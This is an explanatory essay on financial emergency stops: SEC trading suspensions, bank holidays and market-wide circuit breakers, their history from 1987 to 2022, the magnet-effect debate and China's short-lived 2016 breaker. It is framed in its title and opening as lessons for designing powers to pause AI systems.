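# Trading halts, circuit breakers and bank holidays as time-limited emergency powers, and what they suggest for pausing AI systems

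## What these emergency powers are and how they are built

Circuit breakers, trading halts, trading suspensions and bank holidays stop ordinary financial business at short notice and for a limited time. An official, an exchange or a preset rule closes a market, halts trading in one company's shares or shuts the banks, without a prior hearing. The usual justification is that the stop will soon end. Anyone drafting a power to pause an AI system faces much the same design problem, and the United States has more than ninety years of experience with the financial versions.

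A panic or a fraud can do its damage before any court or agency could hold a hearing, and news of the hearing can make the damage worse. Savers who hear that examiners doubt their bank will withdraw their money before the findings are out. In May 1946 federal officials took over the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law behind the seizure in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), pointing to "the impossibility of preserving credit during an investigation".

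In the same opinion, the court called the seizure "a drastic procedure", which officials should use "with disinterestedness and restraint". The association's shareholders alleged that the officials had acted out of malice. The officials alleged mismanagement, including a director's removal of a $50,000 cashier's cheque during an examination. The court did not rule on either allegation. On the day of the seizure, an outsider could not have known whether the officials were trying to rescue the association or harm it, which is the standing objection to letting anyone act before they have to explain why.

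American law accepts the risk within limits. The Supreme Court held in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) that a hearing "at some stage" is enough where only property is at stake. Congress has tied the length of a stop to the amount of process required. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets, can stop trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. The SEC must give notice, offer a hearing and find a violation before it can suspend the registration of those shares for up to twelve months or revoke it.

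The SEC can suspend trading in a security for up to ten days, but its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that assembling the evidence of a market manipulation might take 180 days. That gap creates pressure to extend a short power, although the court described even ten days without a hearing as "an awesome power".

### Markets, banks and why a stop might help

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, is an organised marketplace where people buy and sell shares. American exchanges write and enforce their own rules. Shares not listed on an exchange trade "over the counter", through networks of dealers who quote prices. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 destroyed public confidence in the markets. The SEC describes its mission as protecting investors, keeping markets fair and orderly,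 and helping companies raise capital.

A short seller profits when a share's price falls. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales, updated in September 2026, an investor borrows a share trading at $60, sells it, buys it back at $40, returns it to the lender and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price rises to $80, the investor loses $20, and the potential loss is unlimited because a price can rise without limit. Short selling is mostly legal, and it is often useful because short sellers supply shares when buyers suddenly want them. Driving a price down to frighten other holders into selling is illegal manipulation, but in a crash it can be hard to distinguish from legal short selling.

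Stopping trade might help in several situations. When a company is about to publish important news, a short stop gives everyone time to read it before trading. When the whole market is falling fast, there may be too few buyers left at any sensible price, which the SEC calls exhausted liquidity, and a pause gives buyers time to come back. When the public information about a company looks false, a stop keeps new investors from buying on the basis of it. Warning people beforehand would defeat the purpose in a fraud case. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on trading suspensions, the agency works on them in secret, partly to protect its investigations and partly to avoid harming companies that it decides not to suspend.

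Banks are vulnerable for a different reason. They take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and put the money into loans that they cannot quickly turn back into cash. In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw because they expect the bank to fail, and the rush itself can cause the failure. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even to a bank whose loans are good.

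Some invented figures show how the model works. A bank takes $1 from each of 100 depositors and lends it all out. Each loan returns double the amount lent if it runs to term, but only the amount lent if the bank calls it in early. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 people need their money early, the bank pays them $30, the other $70 grows to $140, and the 75 who waited get about $1.87 each. But if all 100 come at once, the bank can raise only $100, so it pays 83 people and has almost nothing for the other 17. A depositor who could wait but expects a rush therefore does best to join it, however good the loans are.

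Now suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying after 40 withdrawals. If 40 people withdraw, the bank pays out $48, the remaining $52 grows to $104, and the 60 who wait get about $1.73 each. Waiting now pays more than withdrawing, whatever anyone else does, so the patient depositors stay at home and only the 25 withdraw. In this version, the announcement alone prevents the run, and the bank never has to stop paying.

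The result depends on the bank knowing roughly how many people will need cash. If 50 do, the stop at 40 shuts out ten of them, and in the model, money that arrives later is worth nothing to them. Diamond and Dybvig concluded that government deposit insurance can prevent runs without shutting anyone out. Their bank holds riskless assets, so the argument supports stopping a panic at a sound bank but gives no reason to think that a stop would save a bank whose loans have gone bad.

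### Four kinds of stop

A circuit breaker is a published rule that stops trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*, the Dow Jones index fell almost 23 per cent in a day. A trading halt is a stop in trading that an exchange imposes, by rule or by decision. It typically lasts less than an hour, according to *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A trading suspension is an SEC order that stops trading in a share or similar investment. A bank holiday is a government order that closes banks or stops withdrawals for a period. The federal government ordered one nationwide in March 1933.

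The categories overlap in one case, because a tripped circuit breaker causes a trading halt. News reports often use "halt" and "suspension" interchangeably, although a halt is imposed by a private exchange managing its own market and a suspension by a federal agency acting against a company's shares.

### The seven parts of a power

Seven parts are enough to describe any power of this kind, and an invented example shows them more clearly than a real one. In an imaginary farming country, warehouses store grain and issue paper receipts for it. Merchants trade the receipts, and whoever holds one can collect the grain. A dishonest warehouse can issue receipts for grain it does not have, so parliament passes a law that lets an official freeze a warehouse overnight.

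| Part | What it settles | In the grain law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that allows someone to use the power | Inspectors count less grain in the warehouse than its receipts promise |
| Decider | Who may use it | The chief grain inspector, by signed order |
| Scope | What the measure stops and what it leaves alone | Sales of that warehouse's receipts and collections of its grain; other warehouses carry on |
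| Expiry | When the measure ends unless someone acts to continue it | Close of business on the fifth working day |
| Renewal | Whether and how a new order can continue it past that point | Once, for five more days, if the inspector certifies that a recount is unfinished |
| Review | Who can examine the decision, how soon, and with what result | The owner can go to a judge, who must rule within three days and can lift the order |
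| Reopening | How normal activity resumes | The inspector publishes the count, and a single auction sets a price before ordinary trading restarts |

An order that takes effect in this way, without prior notice or a hearing, is a summary order.

A small change to one part can make another ineffective. If the word "once" is removed from the renewal rule, the five-day expiry becomes a formality, because the inspector can sign a new order every Friday for years. Courts call this practice "tacking". Similarly, if the trigger is changed from a grain count to "whenever the inspector believes the public interest requires it", the judge has much less to check, because a count can be compared with the grain in the warehouse.

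The shorter an emergency measure is, the less likely a court is to review it while it still binds anyone. The SEC (2019) suspended trading in Apotheca Biosciences from 1 to 15 July 2019, citing doubts about the accuracy of public information on the company's assets and planned acquisitions. The company petitioned the agency to end the suspension. The SEC's refusal, *In the Matter of Apotheca Biosciences Inc* (2020), is dated 22 December 2020, about seventeen months after the suspension had expired. Such slow review may make the agency more careful next time, but it comes too late to help the company, which is why the invented law gives the judge three days.

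### Ending a measure and undoing its effects

An emergency order that expires on time can still do lasting harm to the people and firms under it, and an order whose effects are reversible won't necessarily expire. People who defend a short stop often assume that if it ends soon, it will do little lasting harm.

Suppose the inspectors miscounted and the warehouse owner was honest. The freeze lapses on the fifth day, as the law provides, but by then the merchants have taken their grain elsewhere and the lender has called in its loan, so the business closes. Now suppose the inspector freezes an empty warehouse with no receipts outstanding and sets no end date. That order could stand for ten years without costing anyone money, and the inspector could lift it in a minute. A critic who judged the two orders only by their length would object to the harmless one.

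A trading suspension can harm a company even after the order expires. The SEC tells investors that a suspension often causes a dramatic fall in a share's price, and that the shares may be worthless if no market for them returns. *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026), by the law firm Hamilton & Associates Law Group, reports that Apotheca called its own suspension a "kill-switch". Apotheca is an interested party, but its complaint is plausible, because suspending one company signals to the market that the regulator has doubts about it, and the signal remains after the order expires. FINRA warns investors not to take the end of a suspension as a sign that the SEC's concerns have gone away. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares at once and singles out no company, so it should do much less of this kind of damage.

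A stop can do lasting harm even when no one is accused of wrongdoing. In the bank example, reopening does not undo the harm to the ten depositors who needed cash during the closure. A time limit restrains the official who holds the power, but how much it protects the people affected depends on what they needed to do during the stop and whether their customers and lenders come back.

### What counts as abuse

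People who lose money in a stop tend to call it an abuse, while those who ordered it tend to defend it as prudent. Four kinds of conduct do count as abuse, and evidence can settle whether each took place.

Officials can misuse the power in four ways. They can use it without its trigger, as when the inspector freezes a warehouse where nobody has counted the grain. They can exceed its scope, for example by also forbidding the owner to sell cattle. They can use it past its expiry, either by having guards enforce the freeze on the sixth day without a renewal or by renewing it twice under a law that allows only one renewal. They can also use it to favour someone, as when the inspector's brother sells his receipts the afternoon before the order, or when the orders fall only on warehouses that compete with the minister's friends.

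This definition leaves out much that people may reasonably dislike. An honest miscount that ruins a warehouse is a harmful mistake, and the remedy is compensation or better counting. A long stop under a law that permits long stops may be bad policy without being abuse. Abuse is also harder to identify with the four tests when the law is loosely drafted. For example, the SEC can suspend trading when, in its own opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it, so it is very hard to prove that the SEC used this power without the trigger.

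In July 2026, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading for ten business days in Chinese companies when the government adds them to national-security lists. Alibaba and Baidu were among their examples. Hamilton & Associates Law Group argues that the SEC could not substitute another agency's list for its own judgement about investors, and that a court might conclude it was using an investor-protection power to conduct foreign policy. Under the four tests, the case would depend on the trigger, specifically whether the commissioners had formed the opinion that the statute requires or had only recited it.

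Favouritism is the hardest of the four to establish, because uneven effects prove little when every stop helps some people and hurts others. The SEC acknowledges that a suspension protects potential buyers of the shares but disadvantages those who already hold them. Evidence of favouritism has to show why the decision-maker chose that target and that moment, or who traded just before the order. In *Fahey*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility of a remedy against officials who destroy an institution's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause". It had no findings on which to judge whether that had happened at Long Beach, because the shareholders had obtained an injunction against the administrative hearing and the trial court had taken no evidence of its own.

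## How a market-wide circuit breaker works

Market-wide circuit breakers cover every share on the American exchanges, along with the options and futures that depend on share prices. The exchanges have rewritten the rules several times since 1988, usually to fix a fault that a bad day of trading had exposed, and many of the details are easier to understand with those faults in mind.

### The crash of 1987 and the first rule

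On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Over four trading days the index fell 31 per cent and American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 per cent of them changed hands. President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, the chairman of an investment bank, and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened.

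The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced much of the selling to a few institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fall to limit losses. Each round of sales pushed prices lower, which triggered another round. Other traders saw this coming and sold first. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Institutions using the strategy assumed that they would always find buyers. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb sales from a few large institutions, but not from all of them on the same day.

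The events of the following day probably did more than the crash itself to bring about circuit breakers. According to the SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), which also covers the 1987 crash, heavy selling on 20 October 1987 led to improvised halts in many individual shares by midday. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with anyone. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, had failed. Prices recovered that afternoon, but the markets had come close to an unplanned shutdown. The task force concluded that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

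An account by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) quotes the task force on the value of a "time-out" in which traders could evaluate prices and exchanges could publicise any imbalance between buy and sell orders. The designers also hoped that a published rule would warn investors, before any crisis, that they might not be able to sell whenever they liked. That warning might discourage strategies like portfolio insurance, which depended on the belief that they could.

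On 19 October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, the SEC approved rules that stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls were about 12 and 19 per cent at the time. A working group of federal financial regulators had proposed the numbers that May. The SEC said the halts were meant to give buyers time to notice a fall and respond to it, not to keep prices from reaching new levels.

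### Why fixed points failed in 1997

A fixed number of points is a poor trigger when prices rise for years. By July 1996 a 250-point fall in the Dow was only 4.5 per cent, and by that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, it was 4.1 per cent. The regulators who proposed the triggers had expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12 and 20 per cent. But the exchanges did not change the triggers until early 1997, when they raised them to 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4 and 8.5 per cent. They had already halved the length of the halts in 1996, to 30 minutes and one hour.

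The new figures were out of date within nine months. On 27 October 1997, amid turmoil in Asian markets, the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., a fall of 4.54 per cent. The exchanges stopped trading for 30 minutes, the first halt under the rule. Most firms that SEC staff later interviewed had simply waited for it to end. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., prices dropped quickly, and the Dow reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30 p.m. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, but it ended the trading day because the market closes at 4 p.m. The next morning the Dow fell a further 2.6 per cent before closing up 4.7 per cent.

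The staff judged that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen by as much as 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The early close also left one firm unable to close out an options position, which cost it more than $1 million, and the staff warned that losses could have been many times worse on a day when more options expired. They also suspected that fear of an early close had sped up the last part of the fall. This is the magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because they expect a halt.

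In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, recalculated in points each quarter. A 10 per cent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. no longer stopped trading. These changes dealt with both complaints, since a moderate fall could no longer trip the breaker and a late one was less likely to end trading before the scheduled close.

### The flash crash and the narrower levels

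The 1998 version, by contrast, failed to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The fall stopped short of the 10 per cent threshold. Even a slightly deeper fall would not have tripped the breaker, because a 10 per cent fall did not trigger a halt after 2:30 p.m.

About one security in seven fell more than 10 per cent below its 2:40 p.m. price, and a few traded at one cent, according to the exchanges' own study, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). In response, the SEC banned stub quotes, which are placeholder offers to trade at absurd prices, and approved separate breakers for individual shares.

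It also approved a new market-wide rule on 31 May 2012, which lowered the levels to 7, 13 and 20 per cent and shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes. The rule replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, because the S&P 500 represents more of the market. It also required the exchanges to recalculate the levels every day and allowed the first two halts to occur as late as 3:25 p.m. The 7 per cent level was a compromise, not the result of a formula. The industry had decided, in effect, to "split the difference", as the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group wrote, after experience had shown that 4.5 per cent was too low and 10 per cent too high.

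A system called limit up-limit down later replaced the individual breakers. It sets a band around each share's recent price and prevents trades outside it. If a share has been trading at $50 and its band runs from $45 to $55, a careless order to sell at any price cannot execute at one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses while the rest of the market carries on.

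Neither a market-wide breaker nor the price bands on individual shares can replace the other. In 2010 some shares collapsed while the index did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. In March 2020 the index fell 7 per cent on four days, triggering a halt each time, but only three S&P 500 shares had paused before the first halt, none before the second or third, and one before the fourth. The exchanges considered whether a large number of individual pauses should trigger the market-wide breaker, but left the question open because March 2020 offered no evidence either way.

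### The rule step by step

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the 2012 design permanent. At 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., a data system that the exchanges share calculates three trigger values from the S&P 500's value at 4 p.m. on the previous trading day and sends them to its subscribers. From 9:30 a.m., when the main trading session opens, the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with the triggers.

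When the index crosses a trigger, the system sends out a breach message. Each exchange then sends a halt message for every share that has its main listing there. With a previous close of 5,000, the rule works like this:

| Fall from previous close | Index value | Reached before 3:25 p.m. | Reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
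| 13 per cent | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Suppose the index reaches 4,650 at 10:40 a.m. Trading stops until 10:55, when the reopening begins. By noon the index has recovered to 4,800, and at 12:30 p.m. it falls back to 4,650. Trading continues this time, because the rule allows only one halt a day at each of the first two levels. At 1:10 p.m. the index reaches 4,350 and trading stops until 1:25. At 2:30 p.m. it reaches 4,000, and the exchanges close an hour and a half early.

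Now suppose the index falls late in the day. It reaches 4,650 at 3:30 p.m. and 4,350 at 3:45, but trading continues both times because the 3:25 cut-off has passed. At 3:55 it reaches 4,000, and the market closes five minutes early. If the index had instead reached 4,650 at 3:24, trading would have stopped until 3:39, leaving 21 minutes for the reopening and a normal close. The cut-off protects the normal close, and losing it was one of the main complaints in 1997.

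Every level is measured from the previous day's close, even after a halt. A market that reopens at 4,650 therefore has to fall another 300 points, about 6.5 per cent of its new value, before trading stops again. Because each level allows only one halt, nobody can use the same trigger to renew the halt if prices are still falling when the 15 minutes are up.

### How trading resumes

The market reopens through a separate auction for each stock. Orders build up before trading resumes, and the exchange then looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 500 shares at up to $46 and another 300 at up to $45, while sellers offer 400 at $44 or more and another 400 at $45 or more. At $46 buyers would take only 500 shares, and at $44 sellers would offer only 400. At $45 all 800 can trade, so everyone trades at that price. If no orders match, the exchange reopens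 the stock by publishing a quote.

After the halt, each share reopens first through an auction on its main exchange. Other exchanges can resume trading it once that auction has finished and they have received new limit up-limit down price bands for the share. The rule ends the halt after 15 minutes but sets no deadline for the auctions. In March 2020, every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and every security within 30, so a "15-minute" halt could prevent someone from trading a particular security for up to 45 minutes.

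Some exchanges also set limits, called collars, on how far an auction price could move, and extended the auction if orders would have produced a price outside them. After the March 2020 halts, exchange-traded products with collars were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening than those without them. Nasdaq, which had not used collars for these auctions, later adopted them.

### Who could override it

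No one at an exchange has to decide whether a fall of 7 per cent warrants a halt, and the published steps give officials no opportunity to hold the message back. To change the triggers, an exchange would have to file a rule change and get the SEC's approval, which took more than eight months for the 2022 order. The SEC has separate emergency powers over the markets, which it used for other purposes in 2001 and 2008, but to cancel a 15-minute halt it would have to issue an order within minutes.

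An automatic trigger depends on whoever takes the measurement. S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, calculates the S&P 500 at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group acknowledged that regulators do not oversee the index and called the lack of a completely independent backup a "single point of failure". The company said it intended to have a separate organisation run an independent backup.

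The exchanges considered using a traded product instead, such as SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. They decided against it because one burst of orders can distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden drop could halt the whole market by mistake, whereas an index of 500 shares is much harder to move.

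### Why shares, options and futures stop together

An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so selling one is a quick way to bet on a fall or protect a portfolio against one. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that the markets for futures, options and shares were economically "one market", because traders constantly link them.

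The main link between the futures and stock markets is index arbitrage. If heavy selling pushes the price of index futures below its usual relationship to share prices, arbitrageurs buy futures, sell the shares in the index and keep the difference, which passes the selling pressure on to the stock market. On 14 October 1987, before the worst of the crash, arbitrageurs sold $1.4 billion of shares in this way, 17 per cent of the day's activity. On 19 October the link broke after midday, when the NYSE's automated order system was no longer useful for arbitrage, and both markets went nearly into free fall.

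If trading stopped only in shares, desperate sellers would turn to futures. Futures prices would fall during the halt, and shares would probably reopen lower to match. Traders who normally use shares to offset their risk in options or futures would be unable to do so.

The task force wanted a single agency to coordinate all this and thought the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was well qualified, but the job remained divided. The SEC oversees shares and share options, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, and the two have relied on the exchanges to adopt compatible rules. Those rules have not always matched exactly. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brought together the heads of both commissions, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, noted that the 1998 rules let futures fall by at most 20 per cent in a day, while shares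 could fall as far as 30 per cent if they did so before 2 p.m.

As each halt approached in March 2020, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses, and kept it open until every share was trading again. Trading stopped on time in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and in most of the roughly 900,000 options series. Some options exchanges were slow to stop, and later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

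The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the main market for S&P 500 futures, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff heard about each halt on the telephone call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays, and the CME let the trades stand.

The exchanges later decided that the futures and share markets should halt together but could reopen at different times. Since October 2020 the CME has reopened its main share-index futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before the share auctions can begin. Share traders can then see the price of S&P 500 futures in a large, active market before committing to their own prices.

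### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 rule went almost eight years without triggering a halt, then triggered four in eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, all at the 7 per cent level.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
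| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The first halt followed a weekend of worsening news about the virus and a collapse in oil prices. The second came after global health authorities declared a pandemic, and the third after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on a Sunday. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of the second trigger. With a previous close of 5,000, as in the earlier example, that gap would be about 41 points.

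Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening because much of the bad news had arrived overnight. The breaker does not begin measuring until 9:30 a.m., although shares also trade earlier. In January 2020 the price of SPY typically moved within a range of 0.66 per cent before the opening. On 16 March the range was about 10 per cent. The breaker halted trading one second after the main session began, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions.

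Futures have their own overnight price limits. Before each of the three early halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen 5 per cent and reached the limit, below which the CME allowed no trades. Share traders could see that the market was heading for a fall of at least 5 per cent at the open, but they could not tell from the futures price whether the fall would reach 7 per cent and trigger the breaker. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent.

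An industry task force had begun reviewing the breaker in late 2019. Some members at first doubted that it made sense to halt a market that had barely opened, and the task force discussed starting the measurement at 9:45 a.m. or using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. It kept the rule unchanged because the opening is often the most volatile part of the day, major news could break at 9:29 a.m., and traders knew what to expect by the fourth halt.

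### From pilot to permanent rule

The SEC had approved the 1988, 1998 and 2012 versions of the breaker as pilot programmes, so the rule was formally temporary. In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges for a full study of the March 2020 halts. Their working group, which had advisers from large trading and investment firms, reported in March 2021 that the breaker had worked as intended and recommended making it permanent without changes. It noted that the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent or more during a trading day only 16 times since 1962.

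The NYSE applied to make the pilot permanent on 2 July 2021. That September the SEC opened proceedings because the proposal did not provide for continuing assessment of the design or require the NYSE to take part in tests. The exchange added both in February 2022, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March, two days before the pilot was due to expire.

Under the 2022 order, the exchanges must analyse any halt and report to the SEC within six months. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 per cent, even if trading never stops, and whenever an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. The quarterly reviews that regulators had expected in 1988 left the triggers unchanged for more than eight years, while rising share prices made them easier to trip. A sharp fall now starts a review automatically, but the exchanges must still propose any new levels and the SEC must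 approve them.

The SEC disagreed with one finding of the exchanges' study, that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but considered the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive, partly because three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was almost no earlier trading that day to compare with what followed.

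## Whether circuit breakers calm markets or hasten the fall

Supporters of circuit breakers predict that a halt gives buyers and information time to arrive. Critics predict that traders who see a halt coming will sell before it starts. Both could be right about the same halt, since it could speed up a fall before trading stops and help to end it afterwards.

Trading halts could calm a falling market by bringing buyers back. When prices are falling fast, someone who sends an order to buy cannot tell what price it will get, and the people who know most about a share's value may decide to wait. The economists Greenwald and Stein modelled this problem in 1991. A halt followed by an auction would reduce the uncertainty, because buyers could see the orders on both sides before committing themselves. But halts could also speed up the fall. In 1989 the economist Miller suggested that traders who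 fear a halt will leave them stuck with a position will hurry to get rid of it. This is called the magnet effect, and SEC staff suspected it after the halts of October 1997.

Thirty years of research did not settle whether circuit breakers calm markets or hasten the fall. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the findings as inconsistent. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied limits on individual shares, under rules that differ between exchanges. Many early studies also used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the last few minutes before a halt.

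### Why a borrower sells before a halt

The most detailed account of the magnet effect is a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). The model has one share, one trading day and two investors. The optimist judges the share's prospects correctly and starts with 90 per cent of the wealth. The pessimist expects the share's value to grow by two percentage points a day less than the optimist does. Because they disagree, the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares, and the pessimist sells short. If the price falls 5 per cent, the market closes for the rest of the day.

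While the market is open, the optimist can manage the debt by selling a few shares whenever the price slips. The optimist can't sell during a closure, when the share's value could fall so far that the debt exceeds everything the optimist owns. Investors in this model refuse any risk of losing everything, so the optimist must have no debt when the market closes. The pessimist must also have no short position by then, because a large rise in the share's value could wipe out everything the pessimist owns.

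Somebody has to take the shares that the optimist gives up, and the pessimist is the only other person in the market. The price must fall until the pessimist is willing to put all their wealth into the share. Write *A* for the optimist's valuation, *B* for the pessimist's and *w* for the optimist's share of the wealth. Without a breaker, the price is a weighted average of the two valuations:

price = 1 / (*w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*)

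At closure the price is simply the lower of *A* and *B*, however little the pessimist owns.

Suppose a quarter of the way through the day the optimist thinks the share is worth $100. Three quarters of a day remain, so the pessimist's valuation is about 1.5 per cent lower, at $98.50. If the optimist holds 90 per cent of the wealth, the price without a breaker would be about $99.85. If the market closed at that moment, the price would have to be $98.50. None of the $1.35 difference comes from bad news about the company. In the full model, the optimist has already lost some wealth by the time a halt is near, and the gap is at most 1.2 per cent.

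The optimist anticipates this. In a market with no breaker, the optimist buys more as the price falls, because the share looks cheaper. As a halt approaches, the optimist stops buying and begins to sell, so the market loses its main buyer. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would. In the model, the share's underlying value varies by 3 per cent a day, and without a breaker the volatility of its price never rises much above that. Just before a halt, volatility reaches 6 per cent early in the day but only 4.5 per cent late in the day, because the closure will be shorter.

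A more volatile price is more likely to hit a nearby threshold in the next ten or thirty minutes, which produces the magnet effect. The breaker does prevent some of the worst days, lowering the chance that the day's high and low will be more than 6.5 per cent apart and raising the chance of a gap between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent.

An earlier theory reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In 1994 the economist Subrahmanyam described traders who have to sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a need for cash. Without the risk of a halt, they would spread their sales over two periods to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt might block the later sales, they sell everything in the first period, when there are fewer buyers. The breaker does more damage in the newer model, because the optimist there would otherwise have been buying, while Subrahmanyam's traders would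 have sold anyway and only change the timing.

The newer model applies only partly to American halts because it assumes that a closure lasts for the rest of the day. Under the present American rule, that happens only after a fall of 20 per cent. A 15-minute halt leaves much less time for valuations to diverge. If two investors disagree by 2 per cent over a full day, the gap over 15 minutes is only about eight cents on a $100 share. A borrower facing a short halt probably has more reason to fear a later halt that closes the market for the day than the short halt itself.

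The investors' refusal to risk ruin matters even more. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the share's value can fall only by a limited amount during a closure, so the optimist can safely keep some debt. When the optimist began with 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth, the breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility. At 90 per cent, the figure in their main example, it raised prices and lowered volatility. The magnet effect in this model therefore depends on how much of the market borrowers own and how much debt they can safely carry through a halt, which regulators would find hard to measure during a crash.

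The final version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), appeared in the *Journal of Finance* and added a test on real prices. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the test used trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold.

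The model predicts this pattern, but a market close to the threshold has also just fallen a long way, and bad news could produce much of the same pattern without a breaker. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). It does harm when it stops people from sharing risk, and it can help when it stops them from betting on mistaken beliefs.

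### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, had fallen 45 per cent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission consulted the public on a breaker that September and announced the final rule on 4 December. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the index in either direction from the previous close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the rest of the day.

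On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. and trading was halted. It resumed at 1:27, the fall reached 7 per cent at 1:33, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. On Thursday 7 January the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57 and lasted about one minute according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, or three minutes according to Liu (2023). Chinese investors had about a quarter of an hour of trading that day. The commission suspended the breaker from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market lost more than 10 per cent.

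The narrow gap between the two levels is a plausible cause of the second fall, after trading reopened. An index that has fallen 5 per cent needs to fall only another 2.1 per cent to be down 7. Investors who waited after the first halt therefore risked being unable to sell until the next day. They stood to lose more trading time on 7 January, when about three and a half hours remained at reopening, than on 4 January, when an hour and a half remained. The second fall was also faster on 7 January, as the model of Chen and colleagues would predict, but two days are too few to test the model.

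American experience supports the same suspicion. On 27 October 1997 the two American triggers were equivalent to falls of about 4.5 and 7.1 per cent, almost the same as China's, and the first halt led to an early closure that day too. In March 2020 the first two triggers were falls of 7 and 13 per cent, and none of the four halts led to a second on the same day.

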